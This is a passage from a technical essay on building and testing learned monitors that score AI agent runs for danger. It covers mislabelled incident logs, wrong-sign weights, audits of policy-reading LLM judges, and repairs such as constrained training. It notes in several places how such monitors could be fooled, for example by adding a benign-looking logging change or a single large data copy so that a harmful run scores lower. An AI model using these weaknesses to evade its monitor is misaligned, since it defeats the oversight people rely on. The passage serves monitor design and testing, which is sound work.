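The monitor therefore treats a logging change as reassuring, because 49 of those 65 dangerous runs were mild and mild harms rarely come with a logging change. If the label recorded only severe harm and the training data left out the mild cases, the weight would be

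w = ln[(16/900) / (4/8,100)] = +3.58

so a logging change multiplies the odds of severe harm by 36.

The weight is negative because fitting counts every dangerous run once, which treats severe harm as no worse than mild harm. Designers may not realise they have made this choice. If each severe run counted 3.5 times, the weight would be zero, and if it counted 10 times, the weight would be +0.66. If designers think severe harm is 100 times as bad as mild harm, a run with a logging change has almost 12 times the expected harm of a run without one, yet the fitted monitor gives the run with the change the lower score.

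The pneumonia data provide a real example of how counting both kinds of error equally can go wrong. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained if-then rules on the same 9,847 patients and tested them on the same 4,352, of whom 451 died. They varied how much weight training gave to calling a patient who died low risk, relative to calling a patient who survived high risk.

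| Weight on a missed death | Deaths called low risk | Patients called low risk | Death rate among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 422 of 451 | 98.9% | 9.8% | 89.9% |
| 10 | 88 of 451 | 67.2% | 3.0% | 73.6% |
| 30 | 15 of 451 | 34.9% | 1.0% | 44.6% |

With equal weights, the rules classified almost everyone as low risk, including 94% of the patients who died. Their accuracy was 89.9%, barely better than the 89.6% from classifying every patient as low risk. The doctors on the project thought a usable model should have a death rate of about 1% among the patients it classified as low risk. The rules that met this standard classified fewer than half of all patients correctly.

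These rules returned only a category, so the researchers had to train a new set for each weight. With a model that returns a probability, they could have moved the threshold instead. Moving the threshold would not help in the logging example, because the ranking itself is wrong.

Fitting can also average across groups of cases. In the larger of the two additive models that Caruana and colleagues built, the term for age and cancer together added the most risk for the youngest cancer patients and less for older ones. Among patients without cancer, the same term rose with age. A formula with one weight for age and one for cancer can't represent an age effect that differs between the groups, so fitting produces a compromise that depends mostly on the larger group. Adding all ten pairs of signals raised the AUROC only from 0.8542 to 0.8576, so a team that judged models by AUROC alone might well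 have left them out.

### What more data of the same kind does

Collecting more cases in the same way makes the designers more confident in the wrong weight. The table gives approximate 95% confidence intervals for the three invented examples. These intervals are the usual measure of how precisely a number is estimated from data. The second example assumes 1,000 runs in each department.

| Example | Weight the designers want | Fitted weight | Interval with the original data | Interval with ten times as much |
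|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stop harmful runs | +1.56 | −0.95 | −1.99 to 0.09 | −1.28 to −0.62 |
| One department looks harder | 0 | +1.42 | 0.72 to 2.12 | 1.20 to 1.64 |
| Mild harms outnumber severe ones | Above 0 | −0.47 | −0.73 to −0.21 | −0.55 to −0.39 |

In the first example, the original interval includes zero because the dataset is small, so a careful analyst would hesitate to conclude that logging changes are reassuring. With 10,000 runs, the analyst would no longer have that reason to hesitate, but the conclusion would still be false. More data does fix a different problem, in which a weight keeps changing sign because two signals overlap.

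The pneumonia researchers also had enough data. Cooper and colleagues retrained their neural network on samples of different sizes and found little improvement after about 3,000 patients, less than a third of what they had. In the smaller dataset from 2005, most models were close to their best after 400 patients. More data from the same hospitals would have reflected the same intensive care, so asthma would still have looked protective.

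When labels depend on how closely people look, more data can also mislead anyone who tracks progress. In the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, the gap between groups shrank on the recorded labels while it grew on the intended outcome. The experiments compared five ways of choosing which cases to label next. One of the five picked cases at random and produced a similar pattern, so the selection strategy was not the cause. Adding signals instead of cases carries the risk that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe, because each new signal gives the model another way to predict how closely people looked.

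A different kind of data helps. For the first problem, designers need to know what would have happened without the intervention. Cooper and colleagues explain that the ideal source would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home. AI developers may have an easier time, because they can sometimes let a stopped run continue in a sealed test environment where it can't harm anyone. For uneven detection, they can investigate a random sample from both departments equally thoroughly.

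When one label covers harms of different severity, a more detailed label is enough to fix the problem. Once severe harm has its own label, the 20 severe runs in the example establish the direction of the weight, with an interval of roughly 2.5 to 4.7. More cases then help, since 200 severe runs would narrow the interval to about 3.2 to 3.9.

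## Testing a trained monitor against the criteria

Before using a trained monitor, a team can test it against its stated criteria, starting with the checks that take the least effort. If the monitor has readable weights, the team can inspect them. With any monitor, the team can compare scores on pairs of runs that differ in one signal, then measure performance on a small set of runs labelled according to the criteria. Judges that read a written policy need further tests, because rewording the policy can change their verdicts. If the team finds a contradiction, it still has to work out the cause.

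### Reading the weights

The size of a weight depends on the units of its signal. Suppose the three-signal monitor counted steps instead of recording whether a run was long, and had a weight of 0.01 for each step and 1.5 for a logging change. If the number of steps has a standard deviation of 100, an increase of one standard deviation adds 1.0 to the log-odds. A logging change that occurs in 10% of runs has a standard deviation of 0.3, so an increase of one standard deviation adds only 0.45. Length therefore accounts for more of the variation in scores than logging does, despite its smaller weight. Standardising the signals before fitting (subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation) makes this visible in the weights and leaves their signs unchanged.

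Standardised weights can be misleading when checking an order commitment, because a rare signal has a small standard deviation, which shrinks its standardised weight. To check that unauthorised data access outranks a logging change, designers should compare their unstandardised weights, which are the amounts each adds to the score when present.

Resampling shows how much a weight could vary by chance. The team draws a new dataset of the same size from the training runs, allowing repeats, and refits the monitor. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the fitted values gives an approximate confidence interval. If a weight is negative in 400 of the 1,000 rounds, the team can't tell from the data whether it should be positive or negative. When many runs come from the same task, the team should draw whole tasks instead of single runs, or the interval will be too narrow.

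Intervals are often wide when two signals overlap. Suppose a monitor counts the files an agent read without permission and the megabytes in those files. Both signals are standardised, their correlation is 0.98, and each should have a weight of 0.5. In linear regression, which behaves much like logistic regression here, overlap multiplies the standard error of each weight by

1 / √(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 5

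The overlap raises the standard error of each weight from, say, 0.1 to 0.5, so one of the two weights will come out negative in about a third of datasets of this size. Their sum still has a standard error of only 0.1, because the data show clearly what happens when both signals rise together.

Suppose the fitted weights are 1.2 for files and −0.2 for megabytes. The resulting scores correlate at 0.99 with the intended ones, so the negative weight does almost no harm on ordinary test data, but it matters when the two signals diverge. If an agent copies one enormous database, so that the megabyte count is two standard deviations above average and the file count is average, the intended score rises by 1.0 and the fitted score falls by 0.4. The training data would contain almost no runs like this, but an attacker could easily produce one.

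*Estimated Parameters Do Not Get the "Wrong Sign" Due To Collinearity Across Included Variables* argues against dropping one of the two signals to fix a wrong sign, on the grounds that wrong signs can come from signals missing from the formula. Overlap between signals makes their weights imprecise but doesn't push them in a particular direction, so a weight that stays negative in nearly every resample needs another explanation. Dropping a signal that matters may also create a new gap in the formula.

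Resampling can't show how a weight depends on the choice of signals. Leamer (2015), in *S values*, treats this as a separate source of doubt and gives a theorem that helps to check it. The theorem uses each weight's t-value, which is the weight divided by its standard error. In a linear regression, removing a signal can't reverse the sign of any weight whose t-value is larger in absolute size than that of the removed signal. For example, removing a signal with a t-value of 2 can't reverse a weight with a t-value of −3. The theorem doesn't cover signals that nobody recorded.

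### A negative weight that improves the predictions

A stable negative weight can also be useful. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example with two signals, s + d and d, in which only s matters. In an agent monitor, s could be the number of logging changes that nobody requested and d the number that the user requested. The monitor receives the total and the number requested, but danger depends only on the unrequested changes.

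| Run | Unrequested changes (hidden) | Requested changes | Total changes | Total − requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Weights of +1 on the total and −1 on requested changes recover the hidden number exactly. The total alone would rank run B above run C, although nothing in B is suspicious. Statisticians call the requested-changes signal a suppressor because it has no connection to danger by itself but removes an irrelevant part of the total.

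Each extra requested logging change raises the total by one, which offsets the −1 and leaves the score the same. Someone who read only the −1 might wrongly conclude that the monitor treats requested changes as reassuring. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes a similar medical case in which a model diagnoses a disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level of a blood marker for the patient's sex. The paper uses such cases to dispute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret.

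### Pairs that differ in one signal

Comparing pairs of runs works for any monitor, including a neural network with no readable weights. The three-signal monitor has only 12 pairs of runs that differ in exactly one signal, so a team can check them all. For a monitor that reads transcripts, the team has to build a sample:

1. Take real runs of different kinds, including some that are already suspicious.
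2. Make a copy of each and insert a step in which the agent turns off logging.
3. Make another copy and insert a harmless step of similar length in the same place.
4. Score both copies. If the copy with the logging change gets the lower score, count a sign contradiction.

The harmless step controls for transcript length, which might change the score by itself. To look for order contradictions, the team inserts a severe harm into one copy and a milder harm into the other, and counts how often the copy with the milder harm scores higher. If the monitor's scores vary for the same input, the team should first measure that variation by scoring each copy several times.

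The team should report the number of pairs that violate the commitment alongside the average change in score. If the logging step raises the score in 170 of 200 pairs and lowers it in 30, the average may look fine even though the monitor violates the commitment in 15% of pairs. The team can then look for what those 30 pairs have in common. It should also record in how many of them the score crosses the flagging threshold, since those contradictions change what gets flagged.

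The edits have to be realistic. In the suppressor example, raising the number of requested changes while holding the total fixed would lower the score, but that edit also removes an unrequested change. A real extra request changes both signals.

Testing pairs can reveal violations, but it can prove that none exist only if the team checks every possible pair. For a weighted sum, a single calculation can sometimes prove this instead. Suppose the team has committed to flagging every run that touches data without permission. Such a run scores lowest when the other two signals are absent, and that score is 11.9%. With a threshold of 10%, the three-signal monitor therefore always meets the commitment.

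Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied the same idea to the last layer of three classifiers that they had trained to detect toxic text. They took the activations produced by 10,000 harmful texts and drew boxes around them. The last step of each classifier is a weighted sum, so the lowest log-odds anywhere in a box is

b + Σ min(wᵢ × lᵢ, wᵢ × uᵢ)

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the smallest and largest values of activation i in the box. For all three classifiers, this calculation found points inside the boxes that the classifier would pass as harmless, despite good results on ordinary tests.

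This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because a box can contain activations that no text produces. The single box for GPT-2 had a precision of only 56% on held-out texts, so it also included harmless texts that the classifier should pass. The method also can't convert a point back into text, so developers have no example to examine. Pairs of transcripts prove less, but developers can read each failure.

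### A small audit set

Pairs show how a score changes, but not whether the monitor catches enough dangerous runs. To measure that, the team needs an audit set of runs that people have labelled by applying the stated commitments directly, without seeing the original labels or the monitor's scores. At least two people should label each run, and any run they disagree on should go back to whoever wrote the criteria.

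Severe cases should be scored separately because they are usually rare. If 60 runs in an audit set of 1,000 are severe and the monitor misses half of them, its overall accuracy falls by only 3 percentage points. In the earlier example with 20 severe runs in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two, so the team would have to search for severe cases or construct them. The mix in the audit set would then no longer match real use, so the team should report recall on severe cases and false alarms on ordinary traffic separately.

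*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) found this problem in language models that grade conversations for safety, comparing small judges with a much larger reference judge, GPT-5. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. For judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters, the figure was about 10%. GPT-5 downgraded its own earlier ratings this way 4% of the time. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, not accuracy, but a judge that downgrades nearly half of the cases GPT-5 rated severe is a poor choice even if it ranks models in the right order.

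A monitor that misses none of the severe cases may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided their sample had more than 30 patients.

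| Severe cases, none missed | Upper limit from 3/n | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A team that finds no misses in 60 severe cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. One miss would raise the limit to nearly 8%. The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety. If only 10 of the 60 cases involve medical records and the monitor misses none of them, the exact limit for that kind of harm is 26%.

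The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the monitor will meet. Sixty variations on one template provide much less evidence than 60 different attacks. The limit is also deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. For example, if a monitor misses nothing in five categories of 60 cases each, the limit for every category is 5%. Averaging the five limits gives 5%, but the 300 cases together support an overall limit of 1% if the categories are equally common. For the same reason, a team shouldn't compare one monitor's upper limit with another's observed miss rate.

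### Testing a judge that reads the policy

Designers can test a judge that reads a written policy by editing the policy as well as the run. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took examples that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". The language model Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to read policies, switched in only 36%. Yet when the policy was complete, DynaGuard was more accurate than Qwen with or without written reasoning, probably because it relied partly on a general concept of harmful content that usually agreed with the policy. Changing the order of the rules also reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the accuracy of Qwen with written reasoning hardly changed.

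In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie tested whether judges can tell a change in what a policy requires from a change in its wording. They used 500 agent runs from two benchmarks and a policy with six criteria, such as whether the agent shared user data without authorisation. They tested four small, cheap judges in the main study and later added a larger one, GPT-5.6-sol.

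They rewrote the policy in three ways that should not affect any verdict. One changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Another replaced words with synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". The third moved exceptions to the front, so a rule against sharing private information without verified authorisation became a statement that sharing is acceptable with authorisation, followed by the prohibition. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default verdict and threshold.

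Judges sometimes change their verdict even when nothing in the input changes. The researchers therefore ran the original prompt three times and subtracted this baseline variation:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change between identical runs

They also wrote a strict and a lenient version of the policy, both covering the same harms. The strict one used phrases such as "must not" and required the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one used phrases such as "should avoid" and favoured "safe" in borderline cases.

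| Judge | Baseline variation | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The small judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when the policy became lenient, and all but one of these changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", so they had clearly taken the threshold into account. But rewriting the policy without changing its meaning also changed verdicts. The paper gives the largest effect as 9.1 percentage points above the baseline, from moving exceptions, although its detailed results include 10.4% for Gemini when only the sentence structure changed. Gemini also returned many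 answers in the wrong format, and counting those as changed verdicts would raise its overall figure from 7.6% to 26.6%.

The researchers checked whether the instability was confined to hard cases by looking separately at the clear runs, which people had labelled the same way under a strict and a lenient protocol. Between 18% and 43% of all flips in the rewriting tests occurred on clear runs after an equivalent rewrite of the policy. The total also includes flips after two rewrites that deliberately shifted the policy's emphasis.

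That range is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of tests. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, two-thirds of the runs with both labels were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. If flips were spread evenly, 40% would therefore come from clear runs with equivalent rewrites. The observed figures were 31% and 43%. Excess flips on clear runs are better evidence, and they ranged from 2.7% to 6.5% for the four small judges, excluding Gemini's unreadable answers. Ambiguity in the runs therefore doesn't explain the effect of wording.

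Switching from the strict to the lenient policy also changed the small judges' verdicts on 30% to 68% of the clear runs, even though human labellers had reached the same conclusion on these runs under both protocols. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because the judges' policies were not identical to the labellers' protocols. Still, designers who soften a policy to allow borderline behaviour should check that the judge hasn't also started to excuse obvious violations.

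GPT-5.6-sol handled changes in wording much better. Equivalent rewrites of the policy changed its verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt, while the lenient policy changed 59% of them, always in the expected direction. The paper still calls it "fragile" and scores it 0.54 out of 1, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70. The score combines excess flips, the direction of threshold changes, and the share of flips under equivalent rewrites that fall on clear runs. That share was 31% for GPT-5.6-sol and is the only reason it lost points. Since rewriting the policy caused no extra flips, the 31% probably reflects ordinary inconsistency between runs. That is still a problem for a monitor, but a team would address it by running the judge several times rather than by rewording the policy.

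Results for one policy may not carry over to another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four small judges to rewrites of the first policy, with 1.1% excess flips, and the most sensitive to rewrites of a second policy, with 6.1%. A team should test the policy it plans to use. Detecting an excess of 5 percentage points over a 5% baseline takes about 185 runs, by the paper's formula. The researchers tested only one large judge and no policies with hundreds of clauses.

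### Finding the cause of a contradiction

When a weight has the wrong sign, the label may be wrong, the designers' factual belief may be wrong, or the weight may mean something different from what it seems to mean on its own. Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, collected 40 examples from economics that illustrate all three. A team should first check for a coding mistake. Kennedy mentions economists who spent a seminar explaining a surprising sign, then discovered that their software had reversed the outcome variable.

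A weight can't be interpreted alone, because it describes the effect of one signal when the others stay fixed. In a formula for house prices that includes floor area, having a family room can get a negative weight, because the room leaves less space for everything else. In a formula for the price of young racehorses, the mother's number of race wins had a negative weight because the formula also contained her prize money. For the same prize money, more wins suggest that she won less valuable races. If an agent monitor uses both the number of deletions and the total number of irreversible actions, the weight on deletions could be negative because, with the total fixed, more deletions mean fewer other irreversible actions, such as payments.

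**The label is wrong.** Regressions of crime on police numbers sometimes suggest that more police cause more crime. One possible reason is that extra police lead to more reports of crime, so recorded crime rises even if actual crime doesn't. Labels in an incident log can be wrong in the same way. Reviewers may also have prevented the harm before anyone recorded it.

The designers may be wrong about the facts. For example, they may expect logging changes to accompany harm when most are routine maintenance. Economists once expected the price of Brazilian coffee to help explain demand for Ceylonese tea, but their model put a positive weight on the tea's own price, implying that demand rose with price. The more relevant substitute was other tea, such as Indian tea.

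Three checks help to separate these explanations. The table assumes that only one applies, although a monitor can have several faults at once.

| Check | Weight can't be read alone | Label is wrong | Belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the warning sign to a run and let related signals change naturally | Score rises or stays the same | Score falls | Score falls |
| Refit without the overlapping signals | Sign often changes | Sign usually stays | Sign usually stays |
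| Investigate similar runs with and without the warning sign | More harm with it, or no difference | More harm with it | Less harm with it |

The investigation takes the most resources of the three checks, but only it can distinguish a wrong label from a wrong belief. In the earlier example, where reviewers stopped most of the harmful runs with logging changes, letting the stopped runs continue in a sealed environment should reveal harm in about 20% of runs with a logging change and 5% of runs without one. With 100 randomly chosen runs of each kind, the expected difference is 15 percentage points, plus or minus about 9, which is usually enough to show which kind is harmful more often.

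Missing signals can complicate the diagnosis. Analysts often ask how influential an unrecorded factor would have to be to reduce a weight to zero, and are reassured if the answer is high. Masten and Poirier show in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that a much less influential factor can be enough to reverse the weight's sign, depending on how analysts measure influence. A team using this kind of check should therefore ask directly how influential a factor would have to be to reverse the sign.

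### When to trust a surprising weight

Designers have good reason to take a surprising weight seriously, because data can correct a factual belief. Kennedy calls a wrong sign a "friendly message that some detective work needs to be done" and recommends that researchers who find no error publish the result. In 1994, for example, David Card and Alan Krueger published their finding that employment rose after a minimum wage increase, contrary to standard theory.

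A team that investigates only the weights it dislikes will tend to confirm its own beliefs. It can keep changing the signals until the sign looks right, and the final formula will then seem to support a belief that the team never tested against the data. In one study that Kennedy cites, the apparent effect of bad weather on share prices changed sign when the researchers changed the definition of bad weather. To avoid this, a team can settle the definitions before fitting, report every version it tried, and apply the same checks to some weights that look right.

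The case for keeping a surprising weight is strong if it has the same sign in new data and in thoroughly investigated runs, and someone can explain why. The designers should then revise the factual belief that the weight contradicts, but not a commitment that expresses a value.

Even an accurate negative weight can be unsafe in a monitor. If logging changes accompany harmless maintenance, an attacker can add one to a harmful run to lower its score. The association held in past runs but may not hold once agents or attackers have a reason to exploit it. Designers may reasonably refuse to give negative weights to signals that an agent can easily produce, and accept some loss of accuracy.

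### Explanations of large classifiers

A large classifier has no weight on "logging changed" to inspect, so developers often use attribution methods, which assign each part of the input a share of the score. These methods can have the same problems as reading weights. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular methods return the weights when applied to linear models. In the suppressor example, they would give requested logging changes as much importance as the total, although requested changes are unrelated to danger. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions* also finds that common explanation methods have this problem.

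Whether this is an error depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) calls a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome, and by that definition the attribution is false. But the monitor does use the number of requested changes, and an auditor may want to know that. The attribution misleads an auditor who takes it as evidence that the monitor treats requested changes as safe.

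Written reasons can make a judge seem easier to check than it is, because the reasons can change along with the verdict. Weng and colleagues describe a case in which an agent republished material from a public-health website. DeepSeek called this safe in all three baseline runs. It did so again after a change of sentence structure, explaining that the agent had retrieved and paraphrased public information. When synonyms replaced some of the policy's words, it called the same case unsafe and cited copyright. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would find it plausible.

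*ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that developers should check whether a guard model's written reasons apply the policy correctly and whether its verdict follows from them. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, includes a test in which models must name every rule that a conversation breaks. A list of rules is easier to verify than a paragraph of reasoning, because an auditor can compare it with the correct list.

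Even when the list is correct, the named rule may not have caused the verdict. To check whether it did, the auditor can delete the rule and run the judge again, as in the experiment with DynaGuard. Attributions can also help by suggesting which pairs of transcripts to build. If an attribution method highlights the word "maintenance" in a transcript, the team can remove the word, leave the agent's actions unchanged, and see whether the danger score rises.

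## Repairing a learned monitor without abandoning learning

A team that finds a contradiction can often repair the monitor and keep training it, but the right repair depends on the cause. If two overlapping signals gave a weight the wrong sign by chance, forbidding that sign is enough. If reviewers stopped the harm before anyone recorded it, the team has to correct the labels or avoid relying on them.

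| Repair | What it changes | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels | The training data | Knowledge of how often the labels miss harm | The knowledge is missing or wrong |
| Constrain the model | The weights that training may choose | Named signals with an agreed direction | Labels that hide a warning leave its weight at zero |
| Make labels from written rules | The source of the labels | Precise rules and a model that applies them correctly | The text doesn't match its label |
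| Supply the policy at run time | What the monitor reads | A judge that follows the policy | Long policies and rules that depend on one another |
| Learn readable rules | The form of the monitor | Named conditions and labelled runs | Wrong labels produce wrong rules |

### Correcting the labels

The simplest correction is to train on a better label, as the health-care researchers did when they replaced cost with chronic conditions. If several labels each record part of what matters, designers can train a model on each and combine the predictions. A team that considers severe harm 100 times as bad as mild harm would use

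expected harm = P(mild harm) + 100 × P(severe harm)

Sometimes nobody has a better label, but designers know roughly how the existing one is wrong. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) uses such knowledge to predict diabetes. The label records whether a person has been diagnosed. Earlier research estimated that 29% of Americans with diabetes and no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. A model trained on diagnoses therefore underestimates risk for everyone, especially uninsured people.

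Their alternative is a measurement model, which describes how the true outcome produces the label. It treats the severity of the disease as a hidden quantity u that depends on a person's characteristics x:

u = xβ + random variation

diabetes if u ≥ 0

diagnosis if u ≥ t + e

The threshold t is 0.38 for uninsured people and 0.21 for the insured, so uninsured people must be sicker before a doctor diagnoses them. The researchers chose these values to reproduce the 29% and 16%. The small positive term e allows for individual differences, such as how readily someone visits a doctor. The researchers then fit β to the diagnoses, and the model uses it to predict diabetes itself.

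The survey they used had also measured blood sugar, so they could check the predictions against actual diabetes. The measurement model did about as well as a model trained on the true outcome. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than ordinary regression's (86.2% against 85.8%), but its predicted risks were close to the true rates for both insured and uninsured people, while the regression's were too low.

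The thresholds had to come from outside the data. A low number of diagnoses could mean that a group is healthy or that doctors are missing its illnesses, and the diagnoses alone can't distinguish the two. The incident log in the earlier example has the same problem. It records 4 incidents in 200 runs with a logging change and 40 in the other 800. If reviewers stop a share *s* of the harmful runs with a logging change, then

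harmful runs = recorded incidents / (1 − s)

The table keeps the 4 recorded incidents fixed and gives the weight that each value of *s* implies.

| Assumed share stopped | Harmful runs with a logging change | Weight on logging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 8 | −0.23 |
| 60% | 10 | 0 |
| 75% | 16 | +0.50 |
| 90% | 40 | +1.56 |
| 95% | 80 | +2.54 |

Designers who are confident that reviewers stop more than 60% of these runs can conclude that the weight is positive, but its size depends heavily on the exact percentage. Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis when outside knowledge is limited. They also applied a measurement model to the simulation of policing and arrests described earlier. The model predicted offending better than regressions with and without the policing signal, but they had given it nearly correct values for the quantities that they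 could not estimate from the data. When they supplied wrong values, the model's errors varied with the level of policing again, and they doubt that anyone could find the right values for real crime.

For an agent monitor, designers can estimate *s* with the sealed-environment test described earlier.

### Constraining the weights

If designers have written down that a signal must never lower the score, they can build that commitment into training. The penalty stays the same, but training may choose only from the weights that the designers allow:

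minimise −Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 for every signal j that the commitments call dangerous

One way to solve this is projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary training step and then moves any forbidden weight to the nearest allowed value. If L is the total penalty and η the size of the step, the update is

wⱼ ← max(0, wⱼ − η × ∂L/∂wⱼ)

Wang and Gupta used this method on models that give each signal its own curve, made of straight segments joined at 20 points. For a constrained signal, no point may be lower than the one before it. In one test, they predicted which of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers would default. The unconstrained model predicted a lower risk for customers five or six months behind on payments than for those two or three months behind, because only 122 customers in the training data were at least three months behind. The constraint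 removed this reversal.

The constraints had little effect on most performance figures. Test accuracy went from 81.55% to 81.60% in a model with two signals, and AUROC stayed at 0.746 in a test on 619,327 school funding proposals. In a credit model with 24 signals, six of them constrained, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute the fall to chance because accuracy on the training data hardly changed, though 1.2 points is a fairly large difference on about 6,000 test customers.

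The constraint worked in the credit example because the reversal came from sparse data. It helps much less when the labels hide the warning. Suppose logging is the monitor's only signal and the team fits its weight to the incident log. The penalty is lowest at a weight of −0.95 and rises steadily as the weight increases, so the best weight that isn't negative is 0, not +1.56. The constraint stops the monitor from treating a logging change as reassuring, but the monitor then ignores the change instead of treating it as a warning.

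| Weight on logging | AUROC on the incident log | AUROC on harm without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| −0.95 (fitted) | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 0 (constrained) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| +1.56 (correct) | 0.44 | 0.66 |

A team that tests these monitors on the log will think that the constraint made the monitor worse and that the correct weight would make it worse still. Wang and Gupta warn that constraints can reduce test accuracy when the training and test data share a bias. The team therefore needs better labels for testing, even if it has too few of them for training.

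Designers could require a weight of at least 1.5, but training on this log would then return exactly 1.5, so they would have set the weight by hand. Requiring logging to outrank another signal doesn't reliably restore the warning either. If logging must count at least as much as length, and neither weight may be negative, training may satisfy both requirements by reducing both weights to zero.

A constraint also applies only to the signals designers specify. If logging changes usually occur in runs that mention maintenance, training can give the word "maintenance" a negative weight, so most runs with a logging change will still score lower. Wang and Gupta say that designers must identify and constrain every relevant input for the method to be fully effective. They add that the method doesn't directly apply to inputs with no natural order, such as photos or voice recordings. An agent's raw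 transcript presents the same problem, because no single input in it represents a logging change.

Neural networks that take named signals can satisfy constraints too. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes soft monotonicity, which penalizes violations during training, from hard monotonicity, which builds the constraint into the network so that no input can violate it. Simple versions of the hard approach could represent only a narrow range of functions. The paper proves that a constrained network of at least four layers, using the common ReLU activation, can approximate any monotone function, so designers can keep the guarantee without giving up flexibility.

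Agent monitors also need to account for earlier events, since a logging change at step 10 may still matter at step 200. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), earlier monotone networks had no readable way to represent how long an event's effect lasts.

### Making labels from written rules

Designers can also replace the old labels with new ones produced from their written criteria. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a constitution, a document that sets out categories of content. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model removes accidental refusals. Each example's label comes from what the developers asked the model to write, not from a rater or an incident log.

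The constitution in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also lists legitimate uses that the classifier must allow, such as journalism and victim support. The developers finalize the constitution before they generate any data, then use it to create harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. These examples make it harder for the classifier to learn the topic instead of the harm, which is what the hate speech detector in the first section did.

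For an agent monitor, developers could generate thousands of severe runs in which the agent covers its tracks and no reviewer is there to stop it. The main risk is that the generated text doesn't match its label or gives the label away. If every generated dangerous run contained the word "disable", a monitor could learn that word and ignore the rest. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes precautions against both problems in a system for legal communications. Code writes a specification for each message, derives the labels from fixed rules, and then generates text to fit. A classifier trained on one set of templates must recognise the templates in the other sets, and the developers rewrite any that it misreads. They also make sure no single word gives away a label.

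Another option is to keep real text and replace only its labels. For a detector of personal information, *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) had GPT-5 Mini relabel about 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. The model followed written definitions of 12 categories, and the developers revised these definitions whenever they found recurring errors in samples of its output. The text stays realistic, but the accuracy of the labels depends on how well the model interprets it.

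Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, separate the language model's reading of the text from the rules, so that an auditor can check each one. Their system decides which of two chatbot answers is preferable. A language model fills in a form with the topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user wants actionable steps and whether the chatbot refuses. Eight hand-written rules turn the form into a verdict. For example, if the topic is sensitive and the user wants actionable steps, a refusal counts as justified and a useful answer counts as harmful. A fixed ranking of the verdicts then decides which answer is better.

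A logic solver confirmed that no form can receive two conflicting verdicts. Gaps are also easy to find; 476 of the 5,120 possible forms match no rule. Anyone can recompute all 465 training labels from the stored forms without rerunning the language model.

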